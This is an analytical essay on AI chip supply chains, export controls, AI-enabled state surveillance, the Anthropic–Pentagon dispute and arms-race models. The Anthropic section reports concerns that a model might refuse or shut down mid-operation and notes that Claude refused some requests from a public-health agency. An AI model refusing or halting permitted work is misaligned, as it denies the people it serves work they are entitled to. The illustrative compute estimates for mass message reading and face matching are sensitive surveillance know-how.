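# How AI surveillance and military competition could lead to conflict over chips and computing power

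## Computing power, the chip supply chain and why states compete over them

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which do the arithmetic of AI models in parallel. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Governments use AI to watch their own people, spy on one another and fight, and all of these uses rely on the same few kinds of chip. A small number of firms, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, design and make these chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China, and China has responded with restrictions on minerals that chipmakers and arms makers need. Some analysts fear that the dispute could lead to the use of force, such as sabotage of data centres or a war over Taiwan.

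### Training a model and running it

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the model, which engineers call inference, produces an answer to a question one token at a time and does not change the parameters.

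A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running at two. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip that is still the field's standard for comparison, might sustain 400 trillion operations a second on such a job. One H100 would need about 500 years to finish, while ten thousand would need about 18 days if they worked together perfectly. Running the finished model takes only 140 billion operations per token, but a popular service produces tokens for millions of people all day, and agents that work on a task for hours use far more tokens than a short chat. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, cites an estimate that running models accounted for about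 a quarter of data-centre capacity demand in 2025 and will overtake training by 2030.

AI models generally become more capable when developers train them with more computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell as a power law of compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the error by about 11%. Small falls in error have accompanied large gains in what models can do, for example in programming and mathematics. A developer with more chips can also try more experiments, let a model work longer on each problem, and run more copies of it at once.

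A good objection to this argument is that better methods get the same result from less compute, and rivals copy them. Späth describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models, whose parameters anyone can download, catch up with the best private ones within months. If so, extra chips give a state a lead of only months, and denying chips to a rival gains it no more than that. Späth also calls the contest between the United States and China "first-past-the-post", which is hard to reconcile with the rubber-band pattern, because coming first matters much less if the other side arrives soon after. The objection is weaker when a state needs to run AI on a large scale. A downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and an army or police force that wants to sift a whole country's video needs a great many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that most AI compute probably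 does not go to the leading labs. A country's total stock of chips is therefore a fairly weak guide to how good its best model is, but a better guide to how much AI it can use.

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the combined power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At these rates, a state cut off from new chips would quickly lose its share of the world's compute. A country that started with 5% and added nothing for a year, while the total grew 3.3 times, would end the year with about 1.5%.

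### One chip, from design software to data centre

An H100 begins as code describing what the circuit should do. Nvidia, a Californian company, writes the code but owns no factory. Its engineers run the code through electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns it into logic gates, places the gates, routes the wires between them, and checks timing and power. A final program checks the layout against the factory's rules, which number more than 25,000 for 3-nanometre chips. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that the whole process takes 12 to 24 months and that three vendors hold over 85% of the market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the largely American software arm of a German group. Some steps are even more concentrated, with Synopsys holding over 90% of the market for one timing check and Siemens over 85% for the final layout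 check. Customers can't easily replace one tool, because changing one step means redoing every step after it, and because the factories specify which checking tools they will accept.

The factory then prints the design. A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps carve it into the material below. Finer patterns need light with shorter wavelengths, and the finest layers of an H100 need extreme ultraviolet light, which the machine makes by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The Dutch firm ASML supplies almost all of the world's lithography machines, according to Späth, and is the only firm that sells the extreme-ultraviolet kind. Because the machines contain American components, the US government has been able to press the Dutch government to refuse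 export licences for China. Späth also reports that former ASML engineers have reverse-engineered an extreme-ultraviolet machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, though as of June 2026 it was unclear whether it fully worked. Chinese chipmakers get similar results from older machines, but less reliably and at a higher cost.

A foundry manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and the foundry for the H100 is TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came next with 5.9%, just ahead of China's SMIC. These shares cover every sort of chip, including simple ones for televisions and power supplies, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing and are a poor guide to how many good AI chips SMIC can make. TrendForce attributed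 SMIC's growth largely to parts for PCs and notebooks and to the minor chips that surround an AI processor. For the most advanced chips alone, Späth puts TSMC's share at 92%, a widely quoted figure that rests on sources from 2021 and 2024. Competition has increased since then. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. Having a product on the market does not mean making it in large volumes, however. TSMC's foundry revenue was still twelve times Samsung's, and its customers had booked all of its 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre capacity.

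Memory matters because AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To produce one token for one user, the 70-billion-parameter model above has to read all of its parameters, about 70 gigabytes if each takes one byte. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the read takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Operators can reduce the waiting, but not eliminate it, by serving many users from each read. Chipmakers speed up the reads with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. Only three firms have a significant share of the HBM market. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports figures from the market researcher Counterpoint that give the two South Korean firms more than four fifths of HBM revenue and the American firm Micron the rest. Their shares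 are changing quickly, and SK hynix's fell from 64% to 50% in a year. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, took 9% of revenue from ordinary memory in the third quarter of 2026, according to other Counterpoint figures in *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026), but no Chinese firm appears in the HBM figures.

The packager joins the processor to its memory stacks by setting them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon full of fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work too. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the packages on boards, typically eight H100s to a server. A data-centre operator links thousands of servers with fast networks and provides power and cooling. By this point each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Demand continues to exceed supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

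A few American companies end up with most of the finished chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so these firms can use more compute than it shows, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to the millions of chips needed to close the gap. The US also leads in the largest AI data centers. In Epoch AI's data for July 2026, Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, found three Chinese sites among the top 60.

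| Stage | Leading firms and their shares | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (Germany/US): over 85% together | Market share, 2025 | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands): almost all | Machines | Späth |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4%, UMC (Taiwan) 3.9%, GlobalFoundries (US) 3.2% | Revenue, Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
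| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33%, Micron (US) 18% | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Jie |
| All DRAM, the wider class of memory | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT (China) 9% | Revenue, Q3 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Five US companies 71%, all Chinese companies just over 5% | Computing power, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

China has a complete chip supply chain of its own, with Huawei as its leading designer of AI chips, but its capacity is limited. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the power of each firm's chips by the number it makes and estimated Huawei's output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not catch up, because export controls restrict what it most needs to grow. China has the advantage in rare earths, at the start of every country's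 supply chain. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, according to Späth, and these metals are used in magnets, weapons and some chipmaking equipment.

### Total processing performance

A government that wants to restrict powerful chips needs a number that tells them apart from ordinary ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export controls, uses total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

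1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

BIS multiplies by bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. At 16 bits the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and 989 × 16 gives the same 15,800. Without that factor, a maker could double or halve a chip's score by quoting a different number format. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest counts. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS ignores it.

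TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic, not the speed of its memory, and as the calculation above showed, memory often decides how fast a model runs. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A chip with a modest TPP may therefore be quite good at running models, which matters for the US rules.

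### Why states compete over chips

"Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the classic account of how states that only want to be safe can still become enemies. Most of what a state does to protect itself, such as raising an army, also makes its neighbours less safe. They can't be sure what the army is for, so they arm as well, and the first state is no better off than before. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one. The second condition applies to AI chips, because the same H100 can train a translation service, pick out faces in a crowd or help to choose targets, and a hall full of them looks the same from outside whatever they are doing. The purpose of a ban on chip sales can also be unclear. Officials in Washington may regard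 it as a precaution, while officials in Beijing see an attempt to hold their country down. But the security dilemma explains a rivalry only to the extent that both sides mainly want safety. If one of them wants dominance, its rival is right to be afraid, and reassurance won't help.

Jervis's theory explains why states would want to hurt each other's supply. The usual reference for how they can do so is "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Farrell and Newman pointed out that economic networks tend to grow hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections. Global trade therefore tends to concentrate power, although people once expected mutual dependence to spread it. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut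 others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

Chips fit the chokepoint half of the theory well, with one difference. A bank cut off from a payment network such as SWIFT loses the service that day, but a Chinese firm cut off from chips keeps those already in its servers, which Washington can't easily take back. The cutoff therefore hurts slowly, by denying the firm newer chips. It still matters because AI chips age quickly, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, and better generations soon replace them. Chip design software is closer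 to SWIFT. Kundojjala and colleagues note that customers now mostly rent it and lose all access when they stop paying.

The panopticon half fits less well, because Nvidia learns little about what a buyer does with a chip after the sale. Companies that keep a connection to the customer learn more. A cloud company that rents out its chips knows who is renting and how much, and design-software vendors keep detailed records of which tools each client's engineers use. A government that cares more about monitoring a rival than about denying it chips might therefore prefer the rival to rent chips from a company under the government's jurisdiction than to own them.

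Some chokepoints give their holders more freedom than others. American control over ASML depends on Dutch cooperation, which Späth attributes to the Netherlands' dependence on the United States for security and parts. China can use its control of rare earths without the help of an ally. Marciniak writes that this kind of leverage may give states power that does not derive directly from military superiority. States could therefore use it as a substitute for force, but it could also give the weaker side in such a contest a reason to turn to force.

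### The claim as a chain

The claim that AI could lead to conflict over chips joins several steps, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

1. **Surveillance and military uses raise the stakes.** States come to see AI as vital to control at home and to victory abroad. This fails if AI turns out to matter less in those fields than its sellers promise, or if modest chips are enough for the work.
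2. **Supply is scarce and concentrated.** Buyers cannot get all the chips they want, and a few firms and countries control the sources. This fails if production catches up with demand or if new suppliers break the chokepoints.
3. **States deny chips to their rivals.** This fails if governments prefer the revenue from sales, or if smuggling and rented chips make denial empty.
4. **The rivals retaliate.** This fails if they have nothing to withhold that hurts, or if both sides see the damage coming and strike a bargain.
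5. **Force follows.** Someone sabotages a data centre, or attacks one, or goes to war over the island where the foundries are. This fails if the ordinary reasons against war are strong enough, as they have been in most trade disputes.

A chain of events like this is less likely than it seems. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and later steps could also happen without the earlier ones. A state could attack a rival's data centres out of fear of what the rival is building, without any prior export controls or retaliation. A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to chips and still destroy much of the world's chip supply.

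## How AI expands state surveillance, and how surveillance draws chips into politics

Labour used to limit how closely a state could watch its people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants for a population of about 16 million, but they could follow only a fraction of the country's calls and letters. Microphones and cameras were cheap to run, but people had to review the recordings. AI takes over much of that work. Whether this makes states compete harder for chips depends on how much computing power surveillance needs, and on how other governments react when they learn whose chips are used for it.

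### From the camera to the police officer

A surveillance system collects data, identifies the people in it, links each person's records and ranks people by how much they interest the authorities. Officials then act on the results. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from China, Russia, Israel, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, using procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and press investigations. It finds that AI matters a great deal at some of these steps and hardly at all at others.

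Collecting surveillance data requires little AI. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, the police run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects biometric and medical records, utility use, locations, phone data and records of second-hand cars. In the United States, a private company, Flock Safety, has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Its customers, who include shops and homeowners' associations, own the data and often share it with the police.

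AI first made a large difference to surveillance in identifying people. A neural network turns a picture of a face into a list of several hundred numbers, called a template, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. The computer compares a new template with the stored ones and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also leads police to stop more innocent ones. A system that makes one false match per 100,000 faces will still make ten a day at a station that a million people pass through daily. Moscow's metro introduced its face-recognition system, Sfera, as a convenient way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

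Joining records is mostly ordinary database work that matches entries by identity number or number plate. Sfera, for example, draws on passport and local-government databases. AI helps when the records are free text, such as an officer's notes, and a program has to work out which names and addresses belong together.

Ranking can rely on crude rules that faster chips would not improve. IJOP uses advanced computer vision to collect data, but Sania and colleagues found that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determine whom the police detain. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to investigate people who seldom used their front door or did not socialise with neighbours.

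People still have to carry out the last step, such as making an arrest. In Moscow, police have arrested former protesters just before big public holidays, when nobody had yet planned a protest. The people assigned to check a system's output may do very little checking. Analysts using Lavender, an Israeli military system that identifies suspected militants in Gaza, reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name. In Amsterdam, by contrast, developers found that their welfare-fraud model, SlimmeCheck, wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others. After a series of bias audits, the city dropped it, making it the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled.

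### Language models as readers

Censoring text was harder to automate than recognising faces. Censors long relied on lists of banned words, which writers get round with allusions, misspellings and jokes. A language model can instead judge what a passage means. In March 2025 Charles Rollet of TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 pieces of text, with instructions for a language model to flag anything sensitive about politics, social life or the military. One text used an old idiom about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which a keyword filter would miss. Rollet could not establish who had built the system.

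OpenAI has published similar evidence from accounts it closed. In February 2025 it described users who had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for searching Western social media for calls to protest against China. The tool seemed to run on openly downloadable models, so closing the accounts would not have stopped it. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. This is evidence only of what someone wanted to build.

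Democracies have started to use the same technique. The journalist Marc Caputo reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. The same month, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. All of this evidence comes from leaks, closed accounts and unnamed officials. It shows that police and intelligence agencies want AI to read people's posts and messages, but nobody outside the agencies has measured how well the AI works or how many people it covers.

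### Facial recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

The evidence on facial recognition is much better. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three sets of Chinese records. The first covers 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. The second contains 28,023 contracts between public-security agencies and facial-recognition firms, found in a search of nearly three million government contracts. One of them was for a system to cover at least 30 million people. The third counts the new software that 7,837 facial-recognition firms registered with the industry ministry.

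To test whether unrest leads police to buy AI, the economists compared each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest. An economic shock might still drive both, so the economists also used the weather. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local weather helps to predict whether it breaks out in a particular prefecture, and weather such as thunder gives the police no other reason to buy facial recognition. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38, but that estimate is less reliable because it depends on how a computer randomly splits the data. Across a hundred different splits, the median was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

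It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly weather that favors protest led to unrest in places with more or less police AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI weakened the link by about a quarter, and the same increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together weakened it by at least half. Cameras alone had no such effect, as one would expect if police had lacked people to watch the footage. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect either. A year after buying AI, police departments were also hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. However, the one-quarter figure is only weakly significant in the simplest specification, and police chose where to build up their AI, so other features of those places could explain part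 of the effect.

The study also found that after a firm's first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, the firm produced about ten more software products over two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. It also produced more products for commercial customers and became three times as likely to start exporting. This is probably because police work gives a firm access to street video and identity records that it can't buy elsewhere, and training its software on this data also improves its products for shops. Registered products are a rough measure of innovation, because a minor program counts as much as a major one.

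So repression and the AI industry have helped each other in China, at least in this field. The economists warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They counted contracts and software, not chips, and their data end before language models became useful.

### How many chips surveillance needs

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of any real system. Suppose a state wants a language model to read every message that 100 million people send, at 50 messages a day and 30 tokens a message. The model uses 30 billion parameters for each token. (Many models have more than that but activate only some of them at a time.) With the rule of two operations per parameter per token:

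100 million × 50 × 30 = 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens a day

1.5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 30 billion = 9 × 10²¹ operations a day

An H100 running at 30% of its 16-bit speed performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the job takes roughly 350 of them. These chips would fit in 44 servers and cost about $10 million. Reading the same messages would take about 870,000 people, each working an eight-hour shift and spending five seconds on each message.

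Real systems would need more computing power, partly because they would have to handle the hours when people send most of their messages. A model that wrote 300 tokens of reasoning about each message would also process eleven times as many tokens as one that only read the messages, and models write more slowly than they read. A sensible operator would use a small model to screen every message and reason only about the ones it flagged. False alarms are likely to be the bigger problem. If the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, officials would face five million false alarms a day. This gives police a reason to want better models, and so indirectly more chips, even when reading messages takes little computing power.

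Video produces far more tokens than text messages. According to Google's 2025 documentation, its Gemini 2.5 models use 258 tokens for each frame and sample one frame a second. At that rate, one camera produces 22 million tokens a day, as many as the messages of about 15,000 people. Newer models can represent a frame with fewer tokens, but the gap remains very large. Ordinary face recognition avoids most of this work because it uses a much smaller network and processes only the faces. The table assumes 25 billion operations to turn a face into a template of 512 numbers, and a direct comparison with every stored template. It excludes finding the faces in the picture, which a small chip in the camera can do.

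| Illustrative task | Operations a day | H100s at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Read all messages of 100 million people | 9 × 10²¹ | 350 |
| Read all messages of 1.4 billion people | 1.3 × 10²³ | 4,900 |
| Match 10,000 faces a day from each of 1 million cameras against 30 million stored faces | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 20 |
| Have a language model view 1 million cameras, one frame a second | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 52,000 |

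Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that Chinese companies had computing power equivalent to about a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Reading every message in a country the size of China would take 0.5% of that, and recognising faces would take almost none. But using a language model to monitor 20 million cameras all day would take all of it, and China has far more cameras than that.

The claim that surveillance drives demand for compute is therefore weak for the kinds of surveillance that states are known to practise. It becomes plausible only if states start using AI to understand video continuously, or set AI agents to investigate people one by one. A rival also can't stop the known kinds of surveillance by restricting chips, because a few dozen servers are easy to buy and a state short of chips would take them from less urgent uses. Sania and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion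 from their cases, that the harm does not depend on highly capable models.

### Xinjiang, the blacklist of 2019 and sales abroad

Surveillance has affected the chip trade mainly by giving the US a reason to restrict it. In October 2019 BIS put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which bars anyone from sending them American goods or technology without a licence. Twenty were police and other government bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. BIS cited their part in the repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It said it would refuse licences by default for most goods. Several of these companies trained their models on Nvidia chips, so the US was restricting some Chinese users' access to AI chips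 on human-rights grounds three years before it restricted access for the whole country.

The Chinese government called the listing interference in its internal affairs. The listing came in the week that trade talks resumed, and although the Commerce Department denied any connection, Beijing's suspicion was understandable, because a measure against abuses in Xinjiang can name the same firms as one against China's AI industry. The listing did not do much to stop surveillance. Hikvision's revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023.

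Reporters then found American chips inside the system. Paul Mozur and Don Clark wrote in the New York Times in November 2020 that Intel and Nvidia chips had powered a police computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, since it opened in 2016. Its machines could process more footage in a day than a person could watch in a year. Both companies said they had been unaware of what they called misuse of their technology. In September 2025 an Associated Press investigation by Dake Kang and Yael Grauer used leaked documents to show how American firms, including IBM, had helped design and equip Chinese policing over many years. Findings like these embarrass the manufacturers and give lawmakers an argument for chip controls that does not depend on forecasts about AI and war. They also help explain the interest in chips that report their location. When BIS announced its general chip controls in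 October 2022, it listed human-rights abuses among its reasons, alongside weapons and military decision-making.

A cloud company can respond to such reports by restricting the customer's access. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September ended the unit's access to some of its services.

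China's sales to other governments widen the dispute. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China had 250 of them and the United States 215, but their buyers differed. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China's surveillance AI is about 22 percentage points more likely to go to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports show no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies are also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, with no rise in purchases beforehand, and their purchases coincide with a decline in the quality of their elections.

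The economists built the data from company announcements and news reports, and they know the value of only about 5% of the deals. American firms might not disclose sales to embarrassing customers, but leaving out the US hardly changes the comparison between China and other exporters. It is less clear that the technology itself weakens elections, because a government that is cracking down may buy cameras, harass the opposition and close newspapers in the same year. The pattern is still enough to worry Washington, because it makes Chinese AI firms appear to support autocracy abroad as well as at home.

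### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States government has also fought over surveillance with an American AI company, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) notes that the Pentagon wanted all lawful uses allowed even in its most sensitive military and intelligence work.

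On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

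Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The legal argument is strong because American law mostly limits how the government obtains information, and puts far fewer limits on what it does with information it already holds. Agencies also buy personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers, according to a 2022 report to the Director of National Intelligence. Much of this data was harmless in practice because no agency had the staff to go through it, so a standard of "all lawful uses" protects people much less once AI can do that work.

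The government's main reason for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk was that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, but objected to a private company having a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. He also said that the company had wanted officials to call it for permission in exceptional cases, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the designation on similar grounds, arguing that a military that depends on a supplier cannot plan around that supplier's control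 over lawful uses. Congress, which unlike Anthropic is elected, can change surveillance law if it is out of date.

Two courts disagreed about whether this justified a blacklisting. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael also emailed the company to say "I think we are very close here", which Lin found difficult to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

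On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. This does not quite contradict Lin's finding, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

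Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes any American firm to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to the summary in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither case depended on whether mass surveillance of Americans with AI would be legal.

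Anthropic's refusal did not deny the government a capability the way a chip embargo is meant to. The company's two limits existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It was not a chokepoint either. Hegseth had told the company that he could choose from many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

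## How AI speeds up military competition

The Pentagon also used Claude in war. According to press reports, it ran inside the Maven Smart System, which helped American commanders choose targets in Iran in 2026. Other armed forces can see what such a system does and may build their own. If the United States then responds with a better one, each side's advances can keep prompting the other's. How far this competition goes depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other, and AI may strengthen those reactions.

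### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to work out the best-known model of an arms race while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model two states hold arms at levels x and y, which change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the first state adds arms. The term ay is its reaction to the rival's arms, and a larger a means a stronger reaction. Richardson called the term −mx fatigue. Arms cost money, so the more a state has, the less willing it is to add more. The constant g stands for grievance, the ambitions and old quarrels that would lead the state to arm even against an unarmed rival. The second equation has the same terms for the second state, with b, n and h in place of a, m and g.

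The build-up stops when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (ng + ah) / (mn − ab) and y = (mh + bg) / (mn − ab)

The two sides settle at these levels only if mn > ab, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. Otherwise, if grievances are positive, both sides arm without limit.

Suppose the two sides are alike, with m = n = 1 and g = h = 1. Grievance alone would lead each side to hold 1 unit of arms. If the reaction strength is r, the rival adds r in response, the first side adds r² in response to that, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the sum 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r), so each side settles at 2 units when r is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. Stronger reactions therefore lead to much larger arsenals well before the race becomes unstable. When r is 1.1, nothing stops the build-up. If one unit of time is a year, two states that start with no arms each reach about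 17 units after ten years, 64 after twenty and 191 after thirty. A calm state can also restrain an excitable one, because stability depends only on the product of the two reaction strengths, ab. With strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, the two sides settle at 10 and 6 units.

The model has a weaker record as a description of real states. Richardson tested it on the two European alliances of 1908 to 1914, whose military spending grew much as the unstable case predicts. But Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending can grow like that even if neither side is reacting to the other, for example because each has a strong arms lobby or both fear a third country. Most reviews of the statistical work have found only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted them better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems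 to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. A runaway race need not end in war either. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations are useful here for keeping track of what AI might change, but not for forecasting.

### How AI could strengthen the reactions

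Satellites can count ships and missile silos, but they can't measure what software can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that even direct tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. A planner who can't see the rival's strength will tend to arm against the high end of the estimates. If the rival has 5 units of strength but the high estimate is 8, a planner who prepares for 8 is arming against a rival 60% stronger than the real one. Some planners will instead underrate the rival, and both sides may then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

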